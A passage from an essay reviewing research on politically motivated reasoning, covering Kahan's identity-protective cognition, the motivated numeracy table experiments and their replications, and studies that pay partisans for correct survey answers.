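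Kahan checked this with an 18-question test that he gave to about 2,000 Americans in 2014. It covered basic facts, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, along with numerical problems and puzzles that tempt people into a hasty wrong answer. Among people with average scores, a liberal Democrat had almost an 80 percent chance of saying that human activity is the main cause of global warming, and a conservative Republican had less than a 20 percent chance. Among people who scored better than about five-sixths of the population, the figures were 90 percent and 13 percent. The most scientifically literate people were further apart, which is the opposite of what the science comprehension thesis predicts. (Whether their reasoning ability caused the gap is a separate question, which Kahan and colleagues tried to answer with an experiment on skin cream and gun control.)

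To test the theory, researchers also need a way to identify a person's group. Kahan often uses two scales of cultural worldview, which Big Think's *Changing Climate Skeptics' Minds* describes. One runs from individualist to communitarian and measures how a person weighs individual rights against the public good. The other runs from hierarchist to egalitarian and measures views on social rank. Egalitarian communitarians tend to accept that climate change is a threat, while hierarchical individualists tend to reject that claim.

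In the 2014 survey, Kahan used party and ideology instead. People's political outlook correlated with how dangerous they thought global warming was (0.65) about as strongly as their party correlated with their ideology (0.64).

Such correlations don't show that people are protecting their place in a group. An individualist who dislikes regulation may be slow to accept that a problem exists if the usual remedy is regulation, even if none of his friends care what he thinks. Kahan needs evidence that the question itself prompts people to declare an allegiance, and his best example comes from a question about evolution.

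For years, American surveys of scientific knowledge have asked whether it is true that human beings developed from earlier species of animals. Among people with average scores on Kahan's science test, those who were not very religious had an 80 percent chance of answering "true", and those who were relatively religious had about a 30 percent chance. Religious people did no better on this question as their scores rose. Kahan estimated that someone in the top 1 percent of scores had a 79 percent chance of solving a very hard problem about the accuracy of breast cancer screening, but that a religious person with the same score had only a 23 percent chance of answering "true" about human origins.

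The gap disappeared when the question began with the words "According to the theory of evolution". Religious people then answered much as nonreligious people with the same test scores did. Kahan concludes that the original question measures people's identity rather than their knowledge. Studies of teaching support the claim that it doesn't measure knowledge. Americans who say they believe in evolution are no more likely than those who don't to understand natural selection, and students who reject evolution can learn the theory well without coming to believe it.

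The new wording shows that religious people don't reject evolution because they are unfamiliar with the theory. But it also changes the question from what people believe to what the theory claims. Someone who sincerely believes that God created the first humans can still correctly answer that the theory of evolution holds otherwise. Her disbelief might come from loyalty to her congregation, trust in scripture, or the comfort she finds in it, and her answers would be the same in each case.

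Kahan used similar wording in a quiz on climate science, with many questions beginning "Climate scientists believe that". People who accepted human-caused warming scored no better than people who denied it. Most people in both parties knew that carbon dioxide raises temperatures, but most also thought, wrongly, that scientists expect global warming to cause skin cancer. Among people with average quiz scores, a liberal Democrat had an 80 percent chance of making this mistake and a conservative Republican 70 percent. Only about a tenth knew that melting the North Pole's ice cap would not raise the sea level, since the ice is already floating. Kahan inferred from the parties' shared answers that knowledge was not driving their dispute.

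The quiz makes it hard to blame the political divide on ignorance of basic facts. It is weaker evidence against distrust, because a conservative may know what climate scientists think and suspect they are wrong. Kahan points to surveys in which Americans of all parties hold scientists in high regard and say their own side agrees with the scientific consensus. He thinks people who deny the consensus in those surveys are refusing to call their own side stupid. He may be right, but a person can respect scientists in general and still distrust climate scientists.

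### Why so few facts become badges

Roughly half of Americans think that antibiotics kill viruses as well as bacteria, yet Republicans and Democrats don't fight about it. Kahan observes that the mistake does people little harm because they go to the doctor when they are ill and take what the doctor prescribes. Being wrong about antibiotics therefore harms a person almost as little as being wrong about the climate. Since this error doesn't divide people by party, Kahan can't explain partisan division by low personal harm alone, and his theory also needs the belief to signal which side a person is on.

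Most scientific questions, including those about antibiotics, cause no political dispute. Nuclear waste frightens people, but X-rays aren't politically controversial. A few people prefer raw milk to pasteurised, but they don't represent any large cultural group. Kahan's explanation is that nobody can check most of what science has discovered, so people copy those around them who seem competent. Every large group includes people who understand science and pass on what they know. He adds that a group which consistently misled its members about matters vital to their health wouldn't last long.

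This process breaks down when a factual claim becomes tied to a status contest between groups. Positions on climate change did not always signal group membership. In 1988, according to Temple Law, George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised to use the power of the White House against the greenhouse effect.

Kahan thinks that some attempts to inform the public have tied beliefs about climate change more closely to political identity. He describes online videos in which the advocacy group Organizing for Action told viewers that 97 percent of scientists agree about global warming, then named a Republican member of Congress as a "climate change denier" and called that politician radical and dangerous. A Republican viewer would mainly learn what the other side thinks of her, and little about the atmosphere.

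Telling people that 97 percent of climate scientists accept human-caused warming seemed to work in a laboratory experiment in Perth, Australia. People who read this message put the figure at 88 percent on average, compared with 67 percent among people who didn't, and they were somewhat more likely to accept human-caused warming themselves. Kahan replies that American opinion hardly moved between 2003 and 2013, despite several published studies of the scientific consensus and a $300 million campaign that featured it. But opponents were campaigning too, and acceptance might have fallen if nobody had publicised the consensus.

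The theory is better at describing which beliefs have become badges of group membership than at predicting which ones will. Fluoride in drinking water once divided Americans by ideology and no longer does. Genetically modified food divides Europeans but, according to Kahan, not the American public. Researchers can identify a badge by finding that groups disagree and that rewording the question narrows the gap, but they can do this only after the dispute has begun.

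### Comfort or standing

Caplan thinks a false belief mainly comforts the person who holds it, while Kahan thinks it mainly protects her standing. The philosopher Dan Williams sides with Kahan. In *The Social Roots of Irrationality* (2022), an essay on a Cardiff University blog, he argues that psychologists have focused too much on the believer's need for reassurance and too little on how her beliefs impress others.

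Frightening beliefs seem to support Kahan's view. Someone who exaggerates the danger of global warming gets no obvious comfort from it, but may gain respect among friends who are also alarmed. Caplan could answer that she enjoys feeling righteous, and he does list a sense of identity among the reasons people want false beliefs. But if he counts every social reward as a pleasure, his theory no longer differs from Kahan's on this point.

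The difference is clearer for Caplan's castaway while he is alone. Under Caplan's theory, he could still adopt a false belief because it cheers him, but under Kahan's he has no reason to adopt a new one. He might keep old ones, because Kahan thinks people protect their ties to others through habits of mind, which can persist after they stop being useful.

The two theories also suggest different ways to change people's minds. Caplan would increase the penalty for error. If the woman in the payoff table lost 20 points for holding the false belief, her totals for following her group would fall from 110 and 10 to 90 and −10, and she would do better to follow the evidence. Kahan would stop the belief from signaling group membership. If her friends no longer cared what she thought about the climate, both rows of the table would be 100 and 0. She would then have no reason to resist the evidence,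 but also no reason to look for it.

Kahan's main example of separating climate science from group identity is southeast Florida. Residents of its four counties disagree about the cause of global warming along party lines, as other Americans do. Yet Republican and Democratic county officials together adopted a climate plan with 110 measures, including barriers to protect hospitals and power plants from the sea, more public transport and stricter energy standards. Large majorities of residents agreed that officials should work to reduce the risks from rising seas. Kahan, who was on a research team that advised the project, says that in national politics the climate question is about whose side Floridians are on, while county officials asked them how to live in a place with a climate problem. Residents attended dozens of open meetings, where they could see neighbours they trusted treating the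 science as ordinary useful information.

Caplan's theory could also explain this example. A Floridian whose house may flood has more to lose by misjudging the sea level than by misjudging the global climate, and her voice counts for more in a county meeting than in a presidential election. The survey questions also differed, and a resident can want a sea wall without believing that humans are warming the planet. To separate the theories, researchers would have to change what an answer means to people's friends while keeping the question and the consequences of error the same.

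### Why believe it and not just say it

Kahan's argument is weakest where it moves from what people say to what they think. The woman in the payoff table would get her 10 points even if she privately accepted the scientists' view and only pretended to agree with the others at dinner.

Williams tries to fill this gap in *Socially adaptive belief* (2021). He argues that people sometimes form beliefs based on how they unconsciously expect others to react, since others often reward unfounded beliefs and punish reasonable ones. His Cardiff essay describes two kinds of these beliefs: those that people benefit from spreading, such as flattering accounts of themselves and their side, and those that display their loyalty.

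A person who pretends to hold a belief has to remember what she is supposed to think and may hesitate at the wrong moment, whereas a sincere believer argues with conviction and has nothing to hide. These advantages of sincerity may be small, but if the belief never affects any decision that matters to her, she loses nothing practical by holding it sincerely.

She doesn't have to decide to deceive herself, either. Kahan reports that people are much readier to regard a scientist as an expert when he supports their group's position than when he opposes it. Someone who does this for years will sincerely think that most experts agree with her. But Williams argues in *The Marketplace of Rationalizations* (2022), much as Kunda did, that people can only believe what they can find a justification for. When many people want to believe the same thing, commentators compete to supply the justifications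 in return for money and status.

This makes sincere belief plausible but not necessary. Most people can fake agreement over dinner, and someone with an important decision to make may be better off privately holding an accurate view. If Williams is right about why sincerity is useful, it should be most common among friends who discuss a subject often and in detail, and pretence should be enough among those who only exchange slogans. People also give their group's answer in surveys, where their friends can't hear them, which suggests that they aren't merely afraid of being punished. Some of them, however, may be engaged in expressive responding, which means answering to show loyalty rather than to report what they believe.

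### Believing at work and disbelieving at home

Kahan approaches this problem through two characters, a Pakistani doctor and a Kentucky farmer. The doctor rejects human evolution as a Muslim but relies on evolution in his medical work. The farmer says that human-caused climate change is nonsense but changes his crops and buys insurance to prepare for it. If such people exist, a person might sincerely believe a claim in one part of his life and sincerely reject it in another, which is a third possibility besides believing and merely conforming.

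In *Pakistani Dr & Kentucky Farmer cause uprising of agitated reflection at Annenberg Center!*, a post on the Cultural Cognition Project's website, Kahan suggests that a belief is always part of a bundle that includes feelings and a readiness to act, and that we misunderstand beliefs if we picture them as switches set to true or false. The Pakistani doctor's belief in evolution enables him to practise medicine, and his disbelief in it enables him to belong to his religious community. The two attitudes would conflict only if practising medicine and belonging to that community got in each other's way.

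Another explanation, described in *Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition*, is that the mind stores beliefs in separate fragments tied to particular contexts, so that a person can hold inconsistent beliefs without noticing. But Kahan's doctor notices the inconsistency and says that he sees no problem. Kahan also lists more ordinary possibilities, including that the doctor only says he disbelieves in evolution, or that he accepts some parts of the theory and rejects others. Kahan admits that he remains perplexed and would like experiments to settle the matter.

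The evidence for the doctor is thin. It comes from interviews with 23 physicians of Pakistani origin at a convention in the United States, most of whom accepted evolution. Three rejected it, though two of them still thought it was relevant to medicine. One of the three was willing to accept that microbes and animals evolve, but not humans, so he could treat drug-resistant infections without contradicting himself.

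A larger survey doesn't support the example of the farmer well either. In another post for the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan draws on *U.S. Agricultural Producer Perceptions of Climate Change* (Rejesus, Mutuc-Hensley et al., 2013), which surveyed 1,380 farmers in Mississippi, North Carolina, Texas and Wisconsin. In every state, fewer than half agreed that human activities are changing the climate. Yet nearly 60 percent in Mississippi and Texas expected climate change to alter the mix of crops grown in their area. Majorities in some states thought that farmers would buy more insurance or leave farming. Kahan writes that believers and disbelievers gave much the same answers.

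Rejesus and colleagues report a different pattern among the firmest doubters, the farmers who denied both that science had proved climate change and that humans were responsible for it. Of these farmers, 91 percent expected no change in the mix of crops. About 70 percent of all the farmers expected climate change to alter their yields by no more than 5 percent in either direction. The questions about insurance and leaving farming asked how farmers would respond if extreme weather became more common, so a farmer who thinks it won't can still answer by saying what his neighbours would do.

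Kahan adds that sceptical farmers have already taken up practices that help them cope with a changing climate, such as planting without ploughing. They may do this for other reasons, since ploughing less also saves fuel and protects the soil. A farmer can adapt to worse droughts while blaming them on natural cycles. At least 60 percent of the farmers in each state said that normal weather cycles explain most or all recent changes in the climate.

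Both Caplan's theory and Kahan's could explain a person whose beliefs seem to differ between settings. In Caplan's account, the nationalist shopping for a washing machine gives up some of his belief when acting on it would cost him money, whereas Kahan's farmer keeps both beliefs and uses each where it serves him. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could ask the same farmer the same question about the climate in both settings, which the survey didn't do.

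### When trusting the group is reasonable

Much of what looks like identity protection could be honest trust. Nobody can personally verify the temperature record, the safety of nuclear waste storage and the effects of gun laws, so everyone must rely on other people. Kahan argues that people are better at judging who is knowledgeable among those who share their outlook, and that this usually leads them to the truth. A conservative who trusts conservative friends about the climate is then using a method that has worked for her on many other subjects. She could reach a false belief this way without any wish to protect her standing.

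Kahan's reply relies on how people judge experts. If a person trusted her group only as a guide to the truth, she should revise her view when a well-qualified scientist disagrees with it. Instead, people tend to doubt that the scientist is an expert. But this reply is incomplete, because it can be reasonable to doubt a source who contradicts what one has good grounds to believe. For example, most people would think less of a doctor who told them that smoking was harmless, whatever his qualifications.

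A better reply is that agreement within a group is good evidence only if its members would have said so if they had found the opposite. A hundred friends who each examined the question would be worth listening to, but if they agree because each fears the others' disapproval, they provide little more evidence than one friend would. Trust is therefore reasonable on antibiotics, where nobody loses friends over the answer, and much less so on a question whose answer signals which group a person belongs to. A person who knows her friends would punish dissent has a reason to be less confident in what they all believe, even if she can't check the science herself.

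## Whether stronger reasoning makes people more biased

Kahan's theory predicts that people who reason well will be more likely than others to misread evidence in their group's favour. A skilled reasoner would lose as many friends by dissenting as anyone else, and would gain as little by being right, so she has the same incentive to agree with her group. But she is better at finding support for what the group believes. She can work out that a table of figures or a technical report favours her side, which a less skilled member may not be able to tell.

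Kahan and colleagues predicted that opposing partisans who are good with numbers would disagree more about difficult data than those who are bad with them. Researchers call this effect motivated numeracy, where numeracy means both skill with numbers and the habit of using it carefully. Under the science comprehension thesis, which blames disputes over facts on poor understanding of science, the gap should instead shrink as numeracy rises.

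### A table that misleads

To test the two predictions, Kahan and colleagues needed a problem that most people get wrong but careful people get right. They described a fictional trial of a new cream for skin rashes and showed participants a table like this one:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| **Used the cream** | 223 | 75 |
| **Did not use the cream** | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than people who didn't. Most people take one of two shortcuts, both of which make the cream seem to work. Some compare 223 with 75 and notice that most users got better. Others compare 223 with 107 and notice that more people got better with the cream than without it.

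The first shortcut leaves out the people who didn't use the cream, most of whom also got better. The second doesn't account for the fact that more than twice as many people used the cream as went without it. The correct method is to compare the share of each group that got better. Of the 298 people who used the cream, 223 (75 percent) got better, compared with 107 of the 128 who didn't use it (84 percent), so the people who used the cream did worse.

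The researchers made a second version by swapping the column headings, so that the same numbers showed the cream helping when it seemed to do harm. In two more versions, they replaced the patients with cities, some of which had banned people from carrying concealed handguns. The columns now gave the number of cities where crime rose and the number where it fell. The ban reduced crime in one version and increased it in the other, and each time the shortcuts gave the opposite answer.

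Suppose the numbers show that the ban reduced crime, but seem at first glance to show that it increased crime. A liberal who supports the ban dislikes the apparent result, so she looks again and, if she is good with numbers, finds her mistake. A conservative who opposes the ban likes the apparent result and doesn't look again. If the headings are swapped, their roles reverse. Skill with numbers should therefore help people only when the correct answer suits their politics.

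### What the first experiment found

In spring 2013, 1,111 American adults took a nine-question numeracy test and answered one version of the problem. Overall, 59 percent got it wrong, which is worse than guessing. Numeracy strongly affected how well people read the skin cream data, while politics made no meaningful difference. Among the top tenth of scorers, who got at least seven numeracy questions right, 75 percent of those given the skin cream problem solved it, but only 57 percent of those given the gun problem did.

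Kahan and colleagues then used a statistical model of the answers to compare partisans whose side the correct answer supported with partisans whose side it contradicted. The gap between the two groups was larger among more numerate people. Among those who got seven numeracy questions right, the first group was 45 percentage points more likely to read the gun data correctly, compared with 25 points among those who got three right.

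The gap widened because numeracy helped mainly when the correct answer was welcome. Numerate liberals were 32 percentage points more likely than less numerate liberals to answer correctly when the ban had reduced crime. Numerate conservatives had a 21-point advantage over less numerate conservatives when it had increased crime. When the correct answer was unwelcome, the advantage was only 11 points for liberals and 3 for conservatives.

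These estimates are imprecise. The 45-point gap is 20 points larger than the 25-point gap, with a margin of error of 16, so the true difference could plausibly be as small as 4 points. The 11-point and 3-point estimates had margins of 20 and 16, so numeracy may have helped a good deal with unwelcome answers too. Only about 110 people scored seven or more on the numeracy test, and roughly half of them would have seen the gun problem.

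### A motive to calculate

Even if the effect is real, it may not be the kind of bias that Kahan describes. He defines politically motivated reasoning as giving evidence more or less weight according to whether it suits one's identity. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, by the philosophers Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024), argues that identity affects whether people calculate but doesn't distort the calculation. The liberal who takes a second look at the table does the same arithmetic that she would do for a skin cream, and she gets the right answer. The conservative who stops early has only used a shortcut that most people use, so he hasn't given any evidence the wrong weight either.

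This objection depends on Kahan's narrow definition. A diner who adds up the bill only when the total looks too high will catch overcharges and miss undercharges. His arithmetic is faultless, but the mistakes he leaves uncorrected all favour him. Under Kunda's account of motivated reasoning, in which people search harder for some answers than for others, this would be bias.

Glüer-Pagin and Spectre also find a gap in the explanation. Many numerate people did the full calculation for the skin cream, when neither answer threatened them, so the absence of a threat can't explain why numerate partisans would stop early on the gun problem. Nor could the partisans be avoiding an answer they knew was unwelcome, since they would have to do the calculation to find out what it was. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre suggest that people may avoid calculating on political subjects for fear of what they might find.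 Another possibility is that people see no reason to check a first impression that fits what they already believe, while few have firm beliefs about a new skin cream.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Later experiments have usually found that people read political data more accurately when the correct answer suits their side, but rarely that numeracy widens this gap in accuracy.

The published tallies can be confusing because researchers use the same name for both findings. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, counted four earlier successes, including a replication by Kahan and his co-author Ellen Peters with 1,596 people. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, counted one success by an independent team, six failures and three mixed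 results. The independent success was an Australian study of 504 people that used climate change instead of gun control.

Connor and colleagues also say they reproduced motivated numeracy, but they mean only that people's politics affected their answers. Their 746 participants, most of them British, read data about whether a strict immigration policy reduced radicalisation. The gap in answers between people with opposing values was no larger among the more numerate. This is fairly weak evidence against Kahan, because the researchers had planned to recruit 1,600 people but ran out of money. Their numeracy test was also easy, with an average score of 5.4 out of 7, so it may not have distinguished good reasoners from very good ones.

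Emil Persson and colleagues ran a larger replication in 2021, with 3,000 people. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (Yu and Opfer, 2024) reports that the replication found no general tendency for numeracy to increase the effect of ideology. Stagnaro and colleagues call the replication's results mixed. Yu and Opfer's own experiment, with 1,000 American adults, also did not find this effect when they sorted people by political identity.

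Kahan and Peters had already blamed early failed replications on the samples. In Stagnaro and colleagues' summary, the pair argued that a fair test needs a large sample that represents typical Americans, and that small groups of easily recruited volunteers may miss the effect. This is reasonable, since researchers can't compare numerate and less numerate conservatives if they have recruited hardly any conservatives. In a 2017 guest post on the Cultural Cognition Project's website, Mark Brandt criticised one failed replication on these grounds because it had used 66 students, of whom 1 percent were conservative.

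Stagnaro and colleagues designed their experiment to meet this objection. They recruited 2,355 people from a nationally representative American panel, after one of the original researchers had agreed that it was representative enough. Each participant read a table that used the same numbers as Kahan's and was about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. More numerate people were also more accurate, and the estimated effect of numeracy was nearly the same for welcome answers (0.111) as for unwelcome ones (0.110). If Kahan were right, the effect for unwelcome answers should have been close to zero.

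Taken alone, the gun-control results ran against Kahan's prediction. A welcome answer raised accuracy by about 19 points among people with below-median numeracy, but by only 2 points among those above the median. That difference could be due to chance, since only about 470 people would have seen the gun problem, slightly fewer than in the original study. The pattern resembled Kahan's only on taxes, and that could also have been chance.

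This experiment is the strongest test so far of the claim that numeracy makes partisans more biased, and its results are strong evidence against that claim. People of every skill level still did somewhat better when the answer suited their side, so the experiment doesn't refute identity-protective cognition as a whole.

### Making the answer easier to see

The partisan gap may depend on how hard the table is to read. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (2025), Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues gave British participants fictional data on whether support for Islamic extremism rose or fell in German towns that relaxed their rules on Muslim prayer rooms. They compared people who scored high and low on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, which measures attitudes such as support for tradition and harsh punishment.

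Among high scorers, 64 percent answered correctly when the data showed extremism rising, but only 31 percent did when the data showed it falling. The researchers then showed everyone the same table with the percentages filled in, and the figures became 64 and 62 percent. Among low scorers, who did better when the data showed extremism falling, the gap shrank from 19 points to 13.

In a separate experiment, the researchers gave people a paragraph that worked through the calculation, and the bias fell only slightly. They suspect that many participants didn't read it closely. Gustafsson and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which most of the bias remained even with easier numbers and no percentages. People may keep relying on what they already think unless they can see the answer almost at a glance.

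The main comparisons used only about 320 people with extreme scores in each experiment. No group saw the plain table twice, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. But practice alone wouldn't obviously explain why high scorers improved so much on the unwelcome answer and not at all on the welcome one.

The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people will defend their group's position against any evidence. It fits Kunda's finding that people reach the conclusion they want only when they can make a respectable case for it. Neither experiment found that numerate people were more biased, but they did worse on the prayer-room problem than on a skin cream problem. In the experiment with percentages, they got 75 percent of answers right on the prayer-room problem and 85 percent on the skin cream problem.

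### Loyalty or prior belief

When researchers swap the headings on a table about gun control, they change both whether the result pleases a conservative and whether it agrees with his prior beliefs about guns. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue in *Bayesian or biased?* that experiments of this type therefore can't distinguish the effect of political loyalty from that of prior beliefs. People also judge evidence in light of their prior beliefs when politics isn't involved.

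Relying on a prior belief can be sensible. An accountant who adds up a small shop's sales and gets a billion dollars will assume she made a mistake and start again, but she will probably accept a plausible total. Similarly, a conservative who has read for years that gun bans fail might recheck the table if it first seemed to show that the ban worked, but not if it seemed to show that it didn't, even if he felt no pressure to agree with his friends.

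Still, participants were asked what the numbers in the table showed, and a prior belief can't change the right answer. Someone who answers from memory has misread the table, whatever her reasons. The prior-belief explanation means only that she may not have been protecting her identity.

One result from the original experiment suggests that expectations may matter. A person with average political views and average numeracy was 26 points more likely to read the gun data correctly when the data showed that the ban had increased crime than when they showed that it had reduced crime. Kahan and colleagues hadn't predicted this, and suggested that many people of all political outlooks expected a ban to be ineffective.

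Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) give a clearer example in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*. In October 2020, they showed 1,500 Americans similar tables. One compared how often COVID-19 patients and flu patients had a dry cough. Of the people who saw it, 86 percent concluded from it that a cough was more common with COVID-19, though about half of them had numbers that showed the reverse. Neither political party had a stake in the answer. Most people had presumably heard that a dry cough was a symptom of COVID-19, and that was enough to make them misread the data.

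Maguire and colleagues found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans on masks, lockdowns, vaccines or the drug hydroxychloroquine, and numeracy didn't create one. They conclude that people relied on prior beliefs. But if Democrats and Republicans held opposite beliefs about masks, as polls suggested, relying on those beliefs should have divided them just as party loyalty would. Neither explanation easily accounts for the lack of a significant difference.

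Yu and Opfer found more direct support for the role of prior beliefs. Before showing the table, they asked people what effect they expected the gun ban or the skin cream to have. Higher numeracy widened the gap between people whose expectations the data confirmed and people whose expectations it contradicted, for the skin cream as well as for guns. Group loyalty can't explain the skin cream result, because people's friends have no views about a fictional cream.

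But Yu and Opfer hadn't planned this analysis, and some of their data look strange. Of the people asked about the cream, 57 percent expected a new rash treatment to make rashes worse. More numerate people were also less accurate than others when the cream or the ban had helped, which no theory of numeracy predicts. Some participants may have answered carelessly.

In reply to the prior-belief explanation, Kahan calls identity a "third variable" that causes both a person's earlier beliefs and her reading of new evidence (quoted by Maguire and colleagues). On this account, the conservative is protecting his place among conservatives both when he forms his beliefs about guns and when he judges the table, which is why his judgment appears to follow from his beliefs. This may be true of many people, but someone could also have picked up a belief from loyal friends years ago and now apply it in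 good faith, without caring what they would think.

### How to separate them

Stagnaro and colleagues measured people's beliefs beforehand to see whether politics still mattered. After accounting for those beliefs, they found that accuracy was still 8.1 points higher when the answer suited a person's politics, and a further 6.1 points higher when it matched their prior belief. Both influences seem to be real. The 8.1 points may be too high, though, because survey questions measure beliefs imperfectly, so the estimated effect of politics could include some of the effect of prior beliefs.

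Tappin and colleagues instead compared people with a standard of unbiased learning. They asked 501 Americans how likely it was that each of 16 political statements was true, then showed them the word TRUE or FALSE. Participants knew this signal was correct two times out of three. They later rated each statement again.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the rating that a person should end up with. Let P be her first rating, as a proportion. After the signal TRUE, the new rating should be

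P × 2/3 ÷ [P × 2/3 + (1 − P) × 1/3].

If she began at 60 percent, her estimate should rise to 75 percent after TRUE and fall to about 43 percent after FALSE. Because the formula starts from her own belief, having a strong opinion doesn't in itself make her biased. She would show political bias if her estimate rose above 75 percent when the news was good for her party, or stayed above 43 percent when it was bad.

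Participants also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of puzzles that tempt people into a hasty wrong answer. A typical puzzle of this kind asks how many of a farmer's 15 sheep are left if all but 8 die. High scorers generally ended up closer to the Bayesian figure. They also responded more to good news for their party and less to bad news than low scorers did. Tappin and colleagues found that this difference, which resembles the bias Kahan predicts, came mostly from the low scorers, who reacted too much to bad news and too little to good news. The high scorers were near the correct figure for both.

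An advantage of the study is that it measured what people believed after seeing the evidence, not just how they rated it. These can differ. In Kunda's caffeine experiment, the women who resisted the article still substantially raised their estimates of their own risk. But the study's evidence was a one-word signal, which gives a clever person nothing to argue with. Kahan's prediction concerns complicated evidence, where skill can help someone find a flaw or a hidden pattern, so the study tests only part of that prediction.

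A cleaner experiment would test party loyalty on a question about which people have no prior belief. Researchers could invent a dispute, such as whether a new type of street lighting reduces burglary, and randomly tell each participant that their party supports or opposes the lighting. Participants who trust their party might treat its position as evidence, so the researchers would also need to tell them that its leaders chose a side before anyone had studied the question. Participants would then read the table with 223 and 75 in the top row. If they still favoured their party's answer, loyalty would be the likely cause.

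A second group could hear nothing about the parties and instead first read about an earlier study in which the lighting worked or failed. This would give them a prior belief about the lighting but no partisan reason to prefer either result. If they misread the table in the direction of the earlier study, prior belief would be enough to produce the bias. A numeracy test would show whether skill strengthened either effect.

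The weakness of this design is that a party position learned five minutes ago may mean little to participants. Kahan thinks beliefs become badges of membership through long contests for status, which are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. If loyalty had no effect in the experiment, he could say that the positions in the invented dispute had never become badges.

### Science literacy and climate change

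Kahan wanted motivated numeracy to explain survey results like his own from 2014, in which the most scientifically literate partisans disagreed most about climate change. Those results don't depend on the table experiments. Tappin and colleagues list many similar findings on other topics, including fracking, vaccine safety and whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in 2003. Kahan and others titled a 2012 study of climate opinion *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks*. The word "impact" implies that knowledge polarizes people, but a survey taken at one moment can show only that knowledgeable partisans disagree more.

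Liberals and conservatives could disagree more without any bias in how they reason. Suppose a liberal and a conservative both start out thinking a claim about the climate is 50 percent likely to be true. Each hears reports that are right two times out of three, like the signals in Tappin's study, and treats every report as independent. But they follow different news, so the liberal hears two more reports for the claim than against it, and the conservative hears the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the liberal should now be 80 percent confident in the claim and the conservative 20 percent.

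Two less attentive people might take in only half as much of the same news. The liberal would then see one more report in favour than against, and the conservative one more against than in favour, so they would end up at 67 and 33 percent. The attentive pair are 60 points apart and the less attentive pair only about 33, although all four reasoned in the same way. If people who know more science also follow more political news, a survey could find them more polarised for this reason. They would still be making a mistake by not allowing for the slant of their sources, but they wouldn't be making it to protect their identity.

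Kahan tested this possibility in his 2013 study of ideology and cognitive reflection by giving participants the same information. They took the Cognitive Reflection Test and then judged whether it was a valid measure of open-minded thinking. Some had heard that people who accept climate change score higher on it, and others had heard that sceptics do. Participants on the left rated the test as more valid if they had heard the first claim, and participants on the right if they had heard the second. The difference was largest among participants who had scored well on the test.

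This supports Kahan's prediction in a setting that doesn't involve reading tables. But it has the weakness Tappin and colleagues identify, because a liberal who already thinks climate sceptics are closed-minded has some reason to doubt a test whose results suggest otherwise. People who score well may hold such beliefs more firmly, perhaps because they know more about politics.

The dispute affects how much we can expect from better education. Kahan and colleagues value the teaching of science and critical reasoning but don't expect it to end conflicts like the one over climate change, since the best reasoners would use their skill to defend their side. Stagnaro's results are more encouraging, because they suggest that numerate people are better at reading even unwelcome data. A lesson in comparing proportions might therefore help both liberals and conservatives understand a table about gun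 crime, but it wouldn't change which tables their usual news sources showed them.

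## Whether people sincerely hold the beliefs or only profess them

Caplan and Kahan both claim that people believe the false things they say about politics. But much of the evidence for their theories comes from surveys, which record only people's answers. A Republican who says that unemployment rose under a Democratic president may believe it, or he may know better and want to say something bad about the other side, which is called expressive responding. In the second case, he would have more in common with Brennan and Lomasky's expressive voters than with Caplan's irrational ones.

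Political scientists have tried to distinguish sincere beliefs from merely professed ones by paying people for correct answers. They reasoned that anyone who drops a partisan answer for a few cents never believed it. But Caplan's theory predicts that people will also drop answers they sincerely believed when they are paid to be correct.

### What a payment can change

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, describe a survey answer with a simple model. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one that makes Democrats look good and one that makes Republicans look good. A Democrat thinks her party's answer has a probability p of being correct. She gets an amount of pleasure c from cheering for her side, and a payment I if her answer is correct. The unit for c and I is the satisfaction of giving an answer she is certain is true. Her party's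 answer is then worth

(1 + I) × p + c

to her, and the other answer is worth (1 + I) × (1 − p). She gives her party's answer if c is at least (1 + I) × (1 − 2p).

Suppose a partisan thinks her party's answer has a 0.3 chance of being right, and the value she places on cheering for her party is 0.5. Without a payment, that value only has to reach 0.4 for her to cheer, so she gives her party's answer. A payment of 1 raises the threshold to 0.8, so she switches to the answer she privately thought more likely all along.

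Bullock and colleagues assume that p stays the same when they offer money. Caplan would expect it to change. Suppose that the Democrat gets no pleasure from cheering, but that when nothing is at stake she carelessly and sincerely gives her party's answer a 60 percent chance of being right. The offer of money makes her think again, and she lowers her estimate to 30 percent. A researcher would see the same switch in both cases:

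| | Her belief in her party's answer, unpaid | Her answer, unpaid | Her belief, paid | Her answer, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Only her report changes** | 30% | Her party's | 30% | The other |
| **Her belief changes** | 60% | Her party's | 30% | The other |

A gap between the parties that remains when participants are paid for correct answers is also ambiguous, because it may not reflect different beliefs. A Democrat who thinks both answers equally likely can't expect to earn more by switching, so she may as well give the one that favors her party, however much money is on offer. A Republican who is equally unsure may give the opposite answer for the same reason. To detect such people, Bullock and colleagues also offered some participants a smaller but certain payment for saying "don't know".

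### Paying for correct answers

In October 2008, researchers gave 419 Democrats and Republicans a quiz on subjects such as casualties in Iraq and the economy under George W. Bush, with 20 seconds for each question. About half of the participants earned an entry in a draw for a $200 gift certificate with each correct answer, and each entry was worth roughly 17 cents. The researchers scored answers on a scale from the most Republican to the most Democratic. On the eight questions that clearly divided the parties, the average gap between them was 11.8 percent of the scale without payment and 5.3 percent with it, a fall of 55 percent.

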